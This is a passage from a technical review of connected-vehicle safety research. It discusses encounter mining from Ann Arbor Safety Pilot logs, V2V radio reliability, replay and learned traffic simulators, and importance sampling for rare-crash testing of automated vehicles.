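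This recruitment made sense for a trial that needed many warnings, but it makes the logs a poor guide to how often equipped vehicles would meet in ordinary traffic. The trial also provided a rare test of a simulated network. Sayer (2013), in *USDOT Safety Pilot Model Deployment Overview*, reported that the number of interactions between the built-in cars and other equipped vehicles was within 15 percent of the simulation's prediction. This is some evidence that simulators can predict how often equipped vehicles meet. However, the comparison covers only the total, so the simulation could still have had vehicles meeting in the wrong places or at the wrong speeds. Choosing the second group of drivers for their heavy local driving may also have raised the observed total.

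U.S. DOT has released two months of data from the trial, without video or audio. It removed the beginning and end of each trip to protect participants' privacy, so the public files probably lack many encounters on residential streets, where junctions often have no signals.

### Searching the logs for encounters

Mo and colleagues worked with three years of logs from 137 vehicles. They first deleted points outside the latitude and longitude limits that they describe as downtown Ann Arbor. But the printed limits enclose an area about 300 kilometres across, so this step removes only gross errors in position. They also discarded any trip with a missing point, because a gap can look like a sudden jump in speed.

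Mo and colleagues then looked for pairs of trips that overlapped in time and area. Since n trips form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, 300 trips form 44,850 pairs, and the roughly 6 million trips in the full archive would form about 18 trillion. To avoid checking every pair, they sorted the trips by start time, kept a queue of trips that might still be under way, and compared each new trip only with those in the queue. This cut the running time from 20 minutes to 30 seconds and left about 30,000 pairs of trips.

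A coarse filter then removed pairs of vehicles that never came near each other. Instead of calculating the distance at every point, the program checked it at intervals of

interval = 2 × (1,000 − 100) / (V₁ + V₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the two vehicles' maximum speeds in metres per second. For two vehicles that never exceed 20 m/s, the interval is 45 seconds. Suppose they are at least 1,000 metres apart at one check. To come within 100 metres and be 1,000 metres apart again, they have to close 900 metres and then open up 900 metres, which takes at least 45 seconds. If they are 1,000 metres apart at every check, the program can therefore safely drop the pair. This step removed 30 percent of the pairs.

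For the remaining pairs, the program calculated the distance between the vehicles at every point and kept the stretches where they were less than 100 metres apart. This produced 4,500 encounters.

### Encounters that the search can miss

Discarding every trip with a missing point biases the sample towards short trips. Suppose that a device loses one point in 10,000 at random. At ten points a second, a trip of n points survives with probability

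0.9999ⁿ

which is 84 percent for a three-minute trip, 46 percent for a 13-minute trip (about the average in the trial) and 9 percent for a 40-minute trip. An encounter survives only if both trips do. In practice the losses are unlikely to be random, because GPS reception is worst beside tall buildings and under bridges. Buildings also block drivers' views and radio signals, so the rule may remove some of the encounters that matter most for a junction warning.

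Mo and colleagues considered the loss tolerable because they had more than enough data, but a larger sample selected in the same way has the same bias. They could have split trips at long gaps and interpolated across short ones. A car at 15 m/s moves only 1.5 metres between successive points, so filling in one missing point adds little error.

The matching step has a more serious fault, at least as printed. If a new trip does not overlap a queued trip in both time and area, the algorithm removes the queued trip. This is correct if the queued trip has already ended, because every later trip will also start after it ended, but wrong if the two trips take place at the same time in different parts of town. For example, Anna drives across Ann Arbor from 8:00 to 8:40. Ben starts a short trip in a distant suburb at 8:05, so the algorithm removes Anna's trip from the queue. Carla sets out at 8:20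 and passes Anna at a junction, but the algorithm never compares their trips.

Long trips are again the most likely to lose encounters, because more trips begin during them. Removing a queued trip only once it has ended would fix this. Mo and colleagues released their code separately, so the error may appear only in the printed version.

They also say that the queue makes the computing time grow linearly instead of quadratically, which is true if the same fleet drives for longer. But if the fleet doubles, there are twice as many new trips, and each must be compared with about twice as many queued trips, so the computing time roughly quadruples.

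### Sorting encounters by type

Mo and colleagues described each encounter by how the distance between the vehicles and the angle between their headings changed over time. The angle, which ranges from 0 to 180 degrees, is near 0 when one car follows another, near 90 when their paths cross at a junction, and near 180 when they pass in opposite directions.

To compare encounters, they used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to find the best match between two series. Suppose the distance between two cars, measured once a second, is 80, 60, 40 and 20 metres in one encounter, and 80, 80, 60, 60, 40, 40, 20 and 20 metres in a slower one. Dynamic time warping can match each value in the first series with two in the second, so it treats the two approaches as identical. This helps to identify both as the same kind of encounter, but it is a drawback for safety research because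 the cars in the first have less than half as much time to avoid a collision.

Finally, the researchers used k-means clustering to divide the encounters into three groups. The method assigns each encounter to the group with the nearest average, recalculates the averages, and repeats until the groups stop changing. When they checked the groups by hand, they found that 56.7 percent of the encounters in the car-following group belonged there, compared with 72.6 percent in the intersection group and 79.4 percent in the group for passing in opposite directions. They attribute the poor result for car-following to the many ways the gap between two cars can vary.

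These percentages do not show how many real intersection encounters ended up in the wrong group. In a test of intersection movement assist, more than a quarter of the cases in the intersection group would not be intersection encounters. Even some apparent crossings could be harmless, because the two features do not include height. A car on a bridge and another on the road below can look as if they are about to collide.

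### Traffic as pairs

Six vehicles at a junction form 15 pairs, and the method treats each pair as a separate encounter. This is adequate for some tests of intersection movement assist, which mainly concerns two vehicles. It is less suitable for the emergency electronic brake light, because data on pairs can show that two cars were 60 metres apart when the first one braked, but not whether a truck between them blocked the view.

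Looking only at pairs also obscures the reasons for a driver's actions. If a car waiting to turn left stays put because of a third vehicle, the record of that car and the one behind it shows only that both stopped. The 15 pairs are also not independent evidence, since one hard stop can affect several of them. Mo and colleagues present their pairs as a basis for studying larger groups, which would require joining pairs that share a vehicle and a time.

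### Larger collections of encounters

Mo and colleagues also ran their search on a larger database and found about 50,000 encounters in ten hours. In *Cluster Naturalistic Driving Encounters Using Deep Unsupervised Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) describe what appears to be the same collection, with 49,998 encounters from 1,900 vehicles over 12 days. They randomly selected 10,000 encounters and tried k-means with and without an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a few numbers from which it can approximately reconstruct the original.

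| Share of each group that fits | Mo and colleagues | Li and colleagues, k-means alone | Li and colleagues, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following or driving on the same road | 56.7% | 78.4% | 83.8% |
| Intersection | 72.6% | 41.6% | 73% |
| Opposite directions | 79.4% | 37.9% | 74.4% |
| Passing a stationary or distant vehicle | no such group | 47.6% | 68.2% |

The autoencoder helped a great deal, but its results for intersections and opposite directions were no better overall than those of Mo and colleagues, who had chosen distance and heading by hand. The two studies used different encounters and slightly different groups, so small differences in their results mean little. Li and colleagues also had difficulty identifying lane changes from the GPS paths.

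*Clustering of Driving Encounter Scenarios Using Connected Vehicle Trajectories* (Wang, Ramesh and Zhao, 2018) uses only the 2,568 of the same 49,998 encounters that lasted more than ten seconds. It sorts them into ten groups, including car-following on highways and a rare group of cars driving in opposite directions on highways. Dynamic time warping produced more distinct groups than the neural networks and took two minutes instead of several hours.

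The ten-second minimum is a poor choice for collision research. Suppose two cars approach a junction at right angles, each at 15 m/s, and would reach the crossing point at the same moment. The distance between them shrinks at √2 × 15 = 21.2 m/s, so they come within 100 metres of each other 4.7 seconds before the collision. Even if both continued past the crossing point at the same speed without colliding, the encounter would last only 9.4 seconds, and the filter would delete it. The same crossing at 10 m/s would last 14 seconds and stay in the data. The filtered data therefore over-represent slow encounters, including those in which a driver has already braked.

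*Understanding V2V Driving Scenarios through Traffic Primitives* (Wang, Zhang and Zhao, 2018) divides 976 encounters into 4,126 shorter pieces, such as one car stopping while the other turns, and sorts them into 20 types. One type consists mainly of stationary cars that seem to move because their GPS positions drift. The paper describes the trial's GPS and speed data as of low accuracy and possibly unreliable, which is a reason not to use them to calculate small gaps or short times to collision.

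### Why the logs contain so few meetings

If equipped vehicles mix evenly with the rest, each vehicle in a random meeting is equipped with probability p, the penetration rate, so both are equipped in a share p² of meetings. *Empirical Study of DSRC Performance Based on Safety Pilot Model Deployment Data* (Huang, Zhao and Peng, 2016) estimates that the trial's vehicles made up about 2.5 percent of Ann Arbor's traffic, far below the 10 percent used as an example earlier. At that rate, with even mixing, both vehicles would have been equipped in only about one meeting in 1,600.

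Near-crashes between two equipped vehicles are therefore scarce even in this archive. At the earlier rate of 214 near-crashes per million miles, 25 million miles would include about 5,350. Even if all of them involved another vehicle, that vehicle would have been equipped in only about 130 cases. In the rest, the log might record one car braking hard but not the vehicle it nearly hit.

Equipped vehicles do not mix evenly, however, and uneven mixing increases the number of meetings. If p varies from place to place, then

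average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

For example, suppose that half of all meetings take place in a district where 5 percent of vehicles are equipped and half in a district where none are. The average is still 2.5 percent, but both vehicles are equipped in one meeting in 800, twice as many as with even mixing. The recruitment plan in Ann Arbor relied on this effect. An analyst who divides the number of recorded encounters by p² would therefore overestimate the total for the city.

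Sayer reported that most drivers of the cars with built-in equipment met another equipped vehicle on four out of five trips, and took this as a sign of successful design. But if 2.5 percent of vehicles are equipped, a driver who comes near just 64 vehicles chosen at random has an 80 percent chance of meeting an equipped one. The result is therefore also compatible with equipped vehicles being spread evenly through traffic.

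The two encounter collections provide a rough check of the square law. Mo and colleagues' 300,000 trips over three years average 274 a day, while Li and colleagues' 100,000 trips over 12 days average about 8,300, or 30 times as many. Squaring that ratio and allowing for the shorter period predicts about ten times as many encounters in Li and colleagues' collection, which has 11 times as many. The agreement could be a coincidence. Mo and colleagues state that only 20,000 trips remained after cleaning, and using that figure would make the prediction about 200 times too high.

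### How well the radios worked

In these collections, an encounter means that two vehicles were within 100 metres of each other, whether or not a message got through. About 86 percent of the planned devices could not receive messages, so in roughly three-quarters of random pairs of equipped vehicles, neither vehicle could have received a warning. These pairs are useful as a record of driving without warnings, but researchers need another source for data on radio performance.

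Huang and colleagues measured the range and reliability of radio communication in the Safety Pilot, using messages that roadside units received from about 1,050 of the vehicles between August 2012 and March 2015. On one straight road with few trees, the maximum range averaged around 600 metres. The packet delivery ratio was usually above 70 percent within 150 metres, but much lower in the worst tenth of cases. NHTSA's 2017 proposal would have required a ratio of 90 percent at 300 metres.

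Buildings had a large effect on reception. At one intersection, a building stood between the roadside unit and a side street about 170 metres away. The unit first detected most approaching vehicles at 170 to 220 metres, and only 30 of 813 at more than 220 metres. If the roads meet at right angles, a vehicle 220 metres from the unit is about 140 metres up the side street, or nine seconds from the main road at 15 m/s. That would be enough time for a warning, but the delivery ratio behind the building was much lower than on open roads.

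Other vehicles seemed to block signals too, since the range was longer late at night than during the day. At a site with trees, summer foliage reduced the delivery ratio by up to 10 percentage points. Rain and snow made no clear difference, but the data included only 114 approaches in rain and 227 in snow.

The position of the antenna also affected reception. Most cars had it on the shelf under the rear window, and roadside units received fewer messages from cars driving towards them than from cars driving away. This is a problem for junction warnings, which depend on messages sent ahead of the car. Manufacturers could avoid much of it by putting the antenna on the roof.

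These measurements probably overstate how reliably vehicles would receive each other's messages, because the roadside antennas were about 8.5 metres above the road, high enough to clear most traffic, while a V2V message travels between two antennas at car height. The trial also could not test a crowded channel. The roadside unit that Huang and colleagues studied was receiving from no vehicles more than half of the time, and it never received from more than 17 at once. They found no clear difference in message delivery between one transmitter and six, but this is weak evidence of how delivery would change at an interchange with 800.

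### What GPS logs and cameras each miss

| | Cameras above the road | GPS logs from connected vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles recorded | nearly all in view | only equipped ones, about 2.5% of traffic in Ann Arbor |
| Road covered | from tens of metres to several kilometres | wherever equipped vehicles drive |
| Time per vehicle | seconds or minutes | the whole trip, unless the publisher shortens it |
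| Position errors | centimetres to several metres | large enough to make lane changes hard to identify |
| Causes of a manoeuvre that may be missing | exits, queues and traffic outside the picture | unequipped vehicles, pedestrians and signals |
| Radio messages | none | those sent, plus some received by a minority of vehicles |

GPS logs are better than cameras for studying which kinds of junctions drivers of equipped vehicles pass through and how they approach those junctions from beyond a camera's view, but cameras are better for studying how drivers respond to everyone around them.

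The trial's camera-equipped cars fill part of the gap by detecting vehicles and pedestrians ahead, whether or not they have radios. *TrafficNet* (Zhao, Guo and Jia, 2017) uses data from these forward-facing cameras. Its library contains 104,849 car-following events, 72,886 cut-ins by other cars, and 26,412 pedestrian crossings. Like Waymo's sensors, though, the cameras can't detect a car behind a building until it comes into view.

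Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some events may be mislabeled, and their totals suggest that this is a real problem. Each lane change puts a car in front of at most one follower, so across all traffic cut-ins cannot outnumber lane changes. Yet the library has nearly seven times as many cut-ins as lane changes by the equipped cars themselves. Cars turning in from side roads may account for some of the excess, but the software probably also missed many lane changes or counted other events as cut-ins. A researcher testing a warning on these events should therefore first check a sample against the original video.

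## Recorded traffic used inside simulators

GPS logs and camera recordings show what drivers did, but a new driver warning changes what at least one of them does. To test the warning on recorded traffic, a researcher has to put the recording into a simulator and decide how much of it to keep. Replay keeps every recorded movement except the tested car's. Other methods keep the trips but simulate the driving with a driver model, or use the recordings to train a model that generates new traffic. When a simulation keeps less of the recording, the other vehicles can react more to the tested car, but the result depends more on a model.

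### Replay

Popular simulators usually move the surrounding vehicles by simple rules or by replaying recorded trajectories, according to a survey by Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*. In a replay, the gaps, speeds and lane changes around the tested car come from real traffic. They stay plausible as long as the tested car does roughly what the recorded driver did. A warning is meant to change what the driver does, so replayed traffic can become implausible when a warning system is tested.

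Suppose that a recording contains two cars travelling at 15 m/s, 20 metres apart. After 3 seconds, the leading driver sees a queue and brakes at 3 m/s². The driver behind starts braking one second later, equally hard, and stops 5 metres behind the leader. An engineer now replaces the leader with a car that has the emergency electronic brake light, so its driver learns of the queue sooner and brakes after 1 second instead of 3. The replayed follower still starts braking after 4 seconds. From then on, the gap at time t is

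gap = 20 − 1.5 × (t − 1)² + 1.5 × (t − 4)² = 42.5 − 9t

The follower hits the tested car after 4.7 seconds, at a closing speed of 9 m/s. A real driver would have seen the brake lights and, with the same one-second delay, would again have stopped 5 metres behind.

The simulation counts a crash even though the warning worked. Ignoring every collision in which a replayed car hits the tested car from behind would miss some that point to a real danger. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, argue that a safety assessment has to consider whether an automated car's hard braking could cause the vehicle behind to hit it. Replay cannot show whether the tested car braked too abruptly for a real follower or only earlier than the recorded driver did.

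Replay can also make a car look safer than it is. If a recorded driver slowed down to let another car merge, the replayed driver opens the same gap at the same moment for the tested car, even if the tested car approaches so awkwardly that a real driver would not have let it in.

These errors grow quickly. If the tested car brakes 1 m/s² harder than the recorded one, it is half a metre out of place after one second and 8 metres after four. Replay is therefore most useful when the test does not depend on the traffic behind the tested car, as in the test by Park and colleagues, where the controller drove the last of three cars. It also works for counting how often a warning would have sounded in ordinary traffic, provided that nobody acts on it. It is poorly suited to testing a fleet of equipped cars, because each car that responds to a warning makes more of the recording invalid.

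### Recorded trips with simulated drivers

A researcher can instead keep each vehicle's route, starting time and starting speed, and use a simulator to generate the rest of its motion. Arockiasamy and Vinel (2026) did this with the highD and inD drone recordings in *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data*. They tested whether the radio channel could handle the load if every vehicle had a radio, rather than testing a warning. They included all 110,516 vehicles in highD and 8,233 in inD, apart from parked ones.

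They converted the datasets' road maps into a SUMO network, then matched each recorded position to the nearest network node within 4 metres. The resulting list of nodes gave the vehicle's route. They also took the vehicle's starting position and speed, maximum speed and acceleration limits from the recording. SUMO then simulated the vehicle's movement along the route, replacing the movements recorded between its entering and leaving the camera's view.

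Arockiasamy and Vinel checked the conversion by counting the vehicles and comparing average travel times. No vehicles were missing. On the motorways, the simulated vehicles took 0.3 to 1.2 seconds longer on average than the real ones, depending on the site. At the junctions, their average travel time ranged from 0.1 seconds shorter to 4.2 seconds longer. The largest motorway difference is about 9 percent of the 13.6 seconds for which the median highD vehicle is in view. Errors for individual vehicles can be larger than these averages, because early arrivals offset late ones. Neither check measures the gaps between vehicles.

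Artery, a radio simulator linked to SUMO, handled the messages. Under the European rules, a vehicle sends a Cooperative Awareness Message when it has moved 4 metres, changed its speed by 0.5 m/s or turned by 4 degrees, or when a second has passed since the last message. On the motorways, the 4-metre rule triggered over 80 percent of the messages. A car at 24 m/s covers 4 metres in 0.167 seconds, which is close to the average interval between messages in the simulation.

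| | highD motorways | inD junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Average interval between messages sent | 0.166–0.192 s | 0.287–0.409 s |
| Interval between messages received from farther away | 0.807–1.014 s (beyond 200 m) | 0.432–0.680 s (50–150 m) |
| Packet delivery ratio | close to 100% | 94.3–100% |
| Peak channel load | 0.080, with about 78 vehicles | 0.020, with 16 vehicles |

Channel load here is the channel busy ratio, the share of time in which a receiver senses a transmission. It peaked at 8 percent. The European congestion control system, which holds back messages when the channel is busy, never intervened on the motorways. At the junctions, it discarded about 3 percent of messages on the receiving side, during short bursts.

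The delivery ratios for the motorways are hard to reconcile with the intervals between received messages. If a car sends a message every 0.18 seconds and a distant receiver gets one every 0.9 seconds, about one message in five arrives. With vehicles spread evenly along 420 metres of road, 27 percent of pairs are more than 200 metres apart, so the overall delivery ratio should be nearer 80 percent than 100. The published ratio may leave out messages that were too weak to detect. For a warning system, the long intervals matter more than the delivery ratio, because a car at 30 m/s travels 27 metres in 0.9 seconds.

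The results are also better than those Huang and colleagues measured with real radios in the Safety Pilot, where buildings blocked many messages. Arockiasamy and Vinel attribute the shorter range at junctions partly to limited lines of sight, but describe no buildings in their simulation.

### Does synthetic traffic overstate radio congestion?

Arockiasamy and Vinel conclude that synthetic traffic may overestimate channel congestion, and that real deployments may need congestion control less often than simulation studies predict. However, they did not run any synthetic traffic through the same radio model, so their results do not show an overestimate. They also describe their evaluation as free of traffic model assumptions, although SUMO's driver model determined each vehicle's position after it entered the road.

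The short stretch of road also lowers the channel load, because the simulation contains only vehicles on the filmed 420 metres, whereas a real receiver would pick up vehicles beyond both ends. At the 600-metre range measured in the Safety Pilot, a car in the middle of the segment would pick up signals from 1,200 metres of road, with almost three times as many vehicles at the same density. Scaling the peak load in proportion gives about 0.23, or 0.11 if the range were only 300 metres. Signals too weak to decode also add to the load, because a simulated receiver registers the channel as busy at half the signal strength it needs to decode a message.

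Even a load of 0.23 leaves most of the channel free, so the study provides some evidence that ordinary motorway traffic at these six sites would not overwhelm the radios. But this finding cannot be extended to much denser places. The peak load is about 0.001 per vehicle. At that rate, the 800 vehicles in NHTSA's example of a major interchange would produce a load of about 0.8, although slower traffic would send fewer messages.

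The rule for sending messages may explain part of any difference from earlier simulations. On the highD motorways, the European rule produced 40 to 48 percent fewer messages than a fixed rate of ten messages a second. A study that assumes the fixed rate would therefore predict a higher load even with perfectly realistic traffic.

To test how synthetic demand affects channel load, a researcher could run the radio model once with trips from the converted recordings and once with trips generated from traffic counts at the same site, as modellers normally do when they have no recording. If the roads, driver model and radio settings stayed the same, any difference in channel load would come from the synthetic demand.

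Eisemann, Fehling-Kaschek and colleagues (2024), in *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation*, keep even less of the recording. They filmed a German motorway from an ultralight aircraft and used the trajectories to adjust VISSIM's driver model until the recorded speeds were as probable as possible under the simulation. They reject identical replay because they want to test automated cars against traffic that reacts, in as many variations as needed. Their worked example fits only drivers' desired speeds, not the gaps between vehicles or the way drivers brake, which matter more for a brake warning.

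### Traffic models learned from recordings

Researchers can train a neural network to drive like the people in a recording, instead of adjusting a few parameters of a hand-written rule. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, the network receives a recorded situation and outputs an action, and training reduces the difference between that action and what the driver did. In a simulation, the network uses the map and the recent movements of all the vehicles to calculate probabilities for each vehicle's next short movement. The simulator draws one movement per vehicle, updates the positions and repeats. SMART, one of the leading models, selects each movement from a fixed set, much as a language model selects the next word.

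Such a network can learn behaviour that nobody has written a rule for, like edging forward while waiting to turn left. Because it updates each vehicle's movement at every step, its vehicles can also react to the car being tested, unlike replayed vehicles.

The main public comparison of these models is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Each entrant receives one second of recorded traffic and has to generate the next 8 seconds, 32 times over. The organisers then compare the simulated vehicles with the recorded ones on three groups of measures:

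- how vehicles move, including speed, acceleration and turning
- how they interact, including collisions, time to collision and the distance to the nearest object
- how they keep to the road, including whether they leave it

For each measure, the score reflects how probable the recorded value is, given the spread of the simulated values. As a simplified example, if a recorded car was travelling at between 10 and 11 m/s at some moment, a simulator that gave it a speed in that range in 16 of 32 runs would score higher than one that did so in 2. The total score, between 0 and 1, is a weighted average of the scores for all the measures.

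In *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, Liang (2025) entered SUMO in this comparison, using software that converts Waymo's maps and vehicles into SUMO's format, and also extended the simulations to 60 seconds.

| | SUMO | SMART | TrafficBots v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score over 8 seconds | 0.653 | 0.751 | 0.699 |
| Movement | 0.329 | 0.445 | 0.430 |
| Interaction | 0.715 | 0.805 | 0.711 |
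| Keeping to the road | 0.759 | 0.857 | 0.836 |
| Collision rate over 60 seconds | 0.0047 | 0.0035 | 0.2507 |
| Off-road rate over 60 seconds | 0.0073 | 0.0206 | 0.1526 |

SMART had the highest total score of the models that Liang compared, and SUMO had the lowest. SUMO has fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, compared with SMART's 8 million, but it handled interactions about as well as TrafficBots.

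Some of SUMO's deficit comes from converting the Waymo data. SUMO needs a route for every vehicle, which the data do not provide, so Liang's software estimated the routes, favoring main roads. If SUMO sends a car straight on when the real one turned, the car loses points however well it drives. The software also had to infer many traffic lights, because a Waymo car records mainly the signals that face it. In one scene, the data showed a red light for left-turning cars that were already moving. Liang also added rules that helped SUMO by keeping parked cars still when it would otherwise have driven them away.

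Over 60 seconds, TrafficBots broke down, while SUMO and SMART had few collisions. Liang concludes that SUMO is more stable over long periods than representative learned simulators. The off-road rates support this, but SMART had a lower collision rate than SUMO. SUMO's collision rate is low partly because its car-following rule is designed to prevent crashes.

Both rates are high compared with real traffic. Liang does not say what they are shares of, but if they are shares of vehicles, about one SMART vehicle in 290 collides within a minute. A real vehicle's chance of crashing in a minute would be about one in 1.3 million, assuming a speed of 25 miles an hour and the 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles used by Kalra and Paddock. SMART's vehicles would therefore crash more than 4,000 times as often as real ones. In one of Liang's examples, left-turning cars fail to give way to oncoming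 traffic and several collide. A left-turn warning tested in that traffic would appear to prevent crashes that hardly ever happen on real roads.

The learned models have improved since. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (Xiao, Feng and Yan, 2026) lists results from the 2025 challenge. CAT-K leads with 0.7846, followed by the paper's own RosettaSim, which builds on a small language model, with 0.7833, UniMM with 0.7829, SimFormer with 0.7820 and SMART with 0.7814. SMART scored 0.7511 in the 2024 results that Liang used, so scores from the two years are not comparable, and SUMO's 0.653 cannot be compared directly with the new ones. The top five scores are within about 0.003 of each other, too small a difference to determine which model would give the most reliable test of a warning.

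### Drift in longer simulations

An eight-second simulation is long enough for many encounters at a junction, but too short to follow a braking wave along a motorway. In longer runs, a learned model increasingly has to respond to situations it created. A car that has drifted slightly out of its lane is in a position rarely found in the training data, so its next movement is likely to be worse.

Long runs are also difficult to judge, because vehicles leave and enter the scene, and some simulated vehicles soon have no recorded counterpart. Xiao and colleagues search the recordings for similar scenes and compare the simulated traffic with those. On 8-second runs, where the usual score can also be calculated, their method's results had a correlation of 0.83 with that score, compared with 0.74 for the older method of comparing every simulation with the whole dataset.

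Xiao and colleagues also point out a flaw in comparisons of long simulations. SMART and CAT-K do not add new vehicles, so the road gradually empties and there are fewer chances to collide. In 31-second tests, both scored better than RosettaSim on interactions between vehicles, which the researchers attribute partly to the emptier roads. The same problem would affect a V2V test, since there are fewer potential collisions to warn about as traffic thins out.

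Another approach is to correct the traffic during the run. In *REARL*, Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that simulated motorway traffic gradually became less similar to highD, even when it started out similar. Their system regularly compares speeds and spacing with those in typical highD scenes. When the difference is too large, a language model changes what the simulated drivers do, using a similar recorded vehicle as an example.

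Bi and colleagues' corrected traffic was closer to the recordings than traffic from the earlier system they built on, but the average spacing between vehicles was still wrong by 84 percent. The average time headway was 22.9, which they interpret as more conservative driving. If the unit is seconds, as is usual, a car at 25 m/s would be about 570 metres behind the next one, farther than the stretch of road highD's drone filmed. Traffic this sparse would be of little use for testing a brake warning.

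Even a perfectly stable model would have learned nothing about how people respond to a V2V warning, because the recordings contain no examples. Researchers have to take that response from another source, such as a driving simulator or a field trial, and the estimated benefit of the warning will depend on the response they use.

### Making rare events common

A simulator whose traffic crashes as rarely as real traffic creates a different problem, because most runs contain nothing of interest. Suppose that a dangerous event occurs in a share p of runs. After n runs, the typical error of the estimated share, relative to p itself, is

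relative error = √((1 − p) / (n × p))

For an event that occurs once in 10,000 runs and a relative error of 10 percent, this gives

n = (1 − 0.0001) / (0.0001 × 0.1²) ≈ 1,000,000

Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation and then correcting for it. Let p(x) be the probability of a particular run x in natural traffic, and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic. The estimate from n altered runs is

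estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ Iᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where Iᵢ is 1 if the event occurs in run i and 0 if it does not. The ratio p/q is the weight of the run. If the researcher has made a run a thousand times more likely, it counts for only a thousandth.

Suppose that an ideal alteration raises the event from 1 in 10,000 runs to 1 in 10 and gives every run that contains it the same weight, 0.001. The number of runs needed for a relative error of 10 percent is now

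n = (1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1²) = 900

About 90 of these runs contain the event, and the estimate is 90 × 0.001 / 900 = 0.0001, the correct rate.

In practice, the weights are uneven. A run involves many decisions by many drivers, and its weight is the product of the ratios for all those decisions. Suppose a simulated driver has a natural chance of 0.001 of cutting in at a given moment, and the researcher raises it to 0.1. The weight is multiplied by 0.01 if the driver cuts in and by 0.999/0.9, or 1.11, if not. After 50 such moments without a cut-in, the weight has grown to about 185, and a single crash in such a run could dominate the estimate.

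The method also requires that every event possible in natural traffic be possible in the altered traffic. In practice, each type of dangerous event must be likely enough to appear in the runs. Suppose that half of all dangerous events come from cut-ins and half from sudden braking, and that a researcher raises the cut-in events to 1 in 10 runs but leaves the braking events at 1 in 20,000. In 900 runs, there is a 96 percent chance that no braking event occurs. If none occurs, the estimate will be close to half the true rate, and the small spread in the results will make it look precise.

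### When the traffic model is wrong

Importance sampling corrects for the changes that the researcher made to the simulated traffic, but it cannot correct for errors that were there before. Averaged over the altered runs, the estimate is

Σ q(x) × I(x) × p(x) / q(x) = Σ I(x) × p(x)

The altered probabilities q cancel, but the natural probabilities p remain, and these come from the traffic model. If real drivers cut in dangerously twice as often as the model assumes, so that the real event rate is 2 in 10,000 and the model's is 1 in 10,000, a million plain runs would give an answer close to 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling would give the same wrong answer after 900 runs, with an error margin of about 10 percent, far too narrow to include the real rate.

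Researchers call the method unbiased, which can easily mislead readers. Feng, Sun and colleagues defined the term in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) to mean that their accelerated estimates have the same expected value as estimates from their simulated natural traffic. They also treat results from that traffic as representing real-world safety, because they built it from naturalistic driving data. Whether those results do represent real-world safety depends on how accurately the traffic model reproduces real driving, which importance sampling does not test.

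### Dense reinforcement learning

To find good alterations automatically, Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to control the traffic around an automated car. They used reinforcement learning, so the network tried out actions and learned from rewards, which were higher when the crash estimate had less random error.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because nearly all moments of driving are uneventful, and the network learns nothing about crashes from them. Feng and colleagues therefore removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is why they call the method dense. In one experiment, this removed 99.3 percent of the time steps. They also kept the interventions sparse to prevent the weights from growing too large. At a critical moment, the network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, such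 as cutting in, while all the other vehicles drive naturally.

On a simulated two-lane motorway, the tested car crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million 400-metre runs in natural traffic. Feng and colleagues required a 90 percent confidence interval that extended no more than 30 percent either side of the estimate. Reaching that precision takes about 30 crashes, or 190 million runs, in natural traffic. With the trained traffic, it took an average of 91,000 runs, about 2,100 times fewer.

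Before weighting, the crash rate in the trained traffic was about 20,000 times the natural rate. If all crashes had carried equal weight, about 9,300 runs would have been enough, but uneven weights made the test roughly ten times longer. The saving was still large, and it was similar at a simulated German roundabout, where 3,760 runs replaced 8.9 million. On 25-kilometre trips, it fell to a factor of about 940.

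In one version of the method, the network learned from traffic that followed its own latest strategy. The crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the final estimate was too low. Feng and colleagues avoided this by generating the training runs with a fixed strategy. They could detect the error because they had also run 234 million natural simulations for comparison. A developer who uses the method to avoid running that many simulations could not make the same comparison.

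### The 2026 tests

Much of the same team has since applied the approach to a complete simulated town. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, with six signalised intersections and three roundabouts. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the average rate for human drivers.

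They also checked the traffic model against crash records. With only simulated human drivers, the town had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan records from 2016 to 2021, and the mix of crash types was close to that in Ann Arbor. This is a much more relevant check than average speed or travel time. But a model can produce the right number of crashes for the wrong reasons, for instance if its drivers follow too closely but react too quickly. Liu and colleagues had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times.

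The check also covers only how human drivers behave around each other. Autoware sometimes stopped unexpectedly at roundabouts, a fault its developers have since fixed. A comparison with ordinary crash records cannot establish whether the simulated drivers responded to such stops as real drivers would.

These doubts hardly affect the conclusion about Autoware, which would still crash about 100 times as often as human drivers even if the traffic model exaggerated its crash rate tenfold. Autoware did not need accelerated testing either, because at three crashes per thousand miles, ordinary simulation estimates the crash rate with a relative error of 10 percent after about 33,000 miles. The same precision takes 33 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. Accelerated testing therefore becomes valuable when the car and human drivers have similar crash rates, which is also when errors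 in the traffic model could change which appears safer.

Liu and colleagues also used recordings to build tests of 14 separate driving skills. For cut-ins, they extracted 11,701 examples from the public Argoverse 2 dataset and measured the gap and the difference in speed at the start of each. They calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake to avoid a collision and compared this with how hard human drivers had braked. The hardest cases they used require a level of braking that fewer than 1 percent of the recorded drivers reached.

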